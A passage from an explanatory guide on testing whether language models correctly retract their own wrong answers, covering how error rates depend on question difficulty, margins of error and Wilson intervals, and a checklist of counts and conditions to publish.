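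Even accurate rates apply only to the procedure and questions that produced them. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 working programs, it broke 28 of them. When it also received notes from another model, it broke 100. In arithmetic tests where one model received another's worked solution, rates pooled over five levels of difficulty predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. When all the questions came from a single level, the pooled rates had an average error of 7.1 points, and separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A tester who expects users to ask harder questions than the test contains should therefore measure the rates separately by difficulty.

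### How uncertain the figures are

Scores based on a few hundred answers can be quite imprecise. For a share p of n independent answers, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Model A's recall of 50% was measured on 200 wrong answers, so the margin of error is about ±7 points. If another model retracted 58% of 200 wrong answers, the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, because its margin is about ±10 points. Reducing the margin on model A's recall to ±3 points would take nearly 1,100 wrong answers. A model that is right 98% of the time would have to answer more than 50,000 questions to produce that many.

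The formula works badly when a share is close to 0% or 100%, and a tester should then use a method designed for such shares, like the Wilson interval. For model A's 8 spoiled answers out of 800, the Wilson interval is roughly 0.5% to 2%, or 4 to 16 answers. Repeated runs also add less information than they seem to. Ten runs on each of 20 questions give 200 answers but cover only 20 questions, so the tester should calculate the margin by resampling whole questions, keeping all the runs of each one together.

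### What to publish

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, already included a checklist for research on self-correction. For a test of retraction, the minimum would be:

- **Counts:** the number of right, wrong and withdrawn final answers, listed separately for provisional answers that were right and wrong, with the number explicitly retracted in each group.
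- **Accuracy:** the share of right answers before and after revision, and the share of questions that the model gets right in every run.
- **Retraction:** recall, precision and the share of right answers retracted, with margins of error.
- **Revision:** CL and CS with margins of error, and the same two scores for a fresh attempt.
- **What the user receives:** undisclosed errors and withdrawn answers, as shares of all questions.
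- **Computation:** the extra text and time that revision takes.
- **Unreadable replies:** how many there were and how the software treated them. In one of Zhang's tests, a model had 533 right answers before and after revision. The software had kept the first answer in 432 cases because it found no clear verdict, which the unchanged score would have hidden.
- **Conditions:** the model version, the exact prompts, the answer format, the mix of questions and the point at which an answer counts as delivered.
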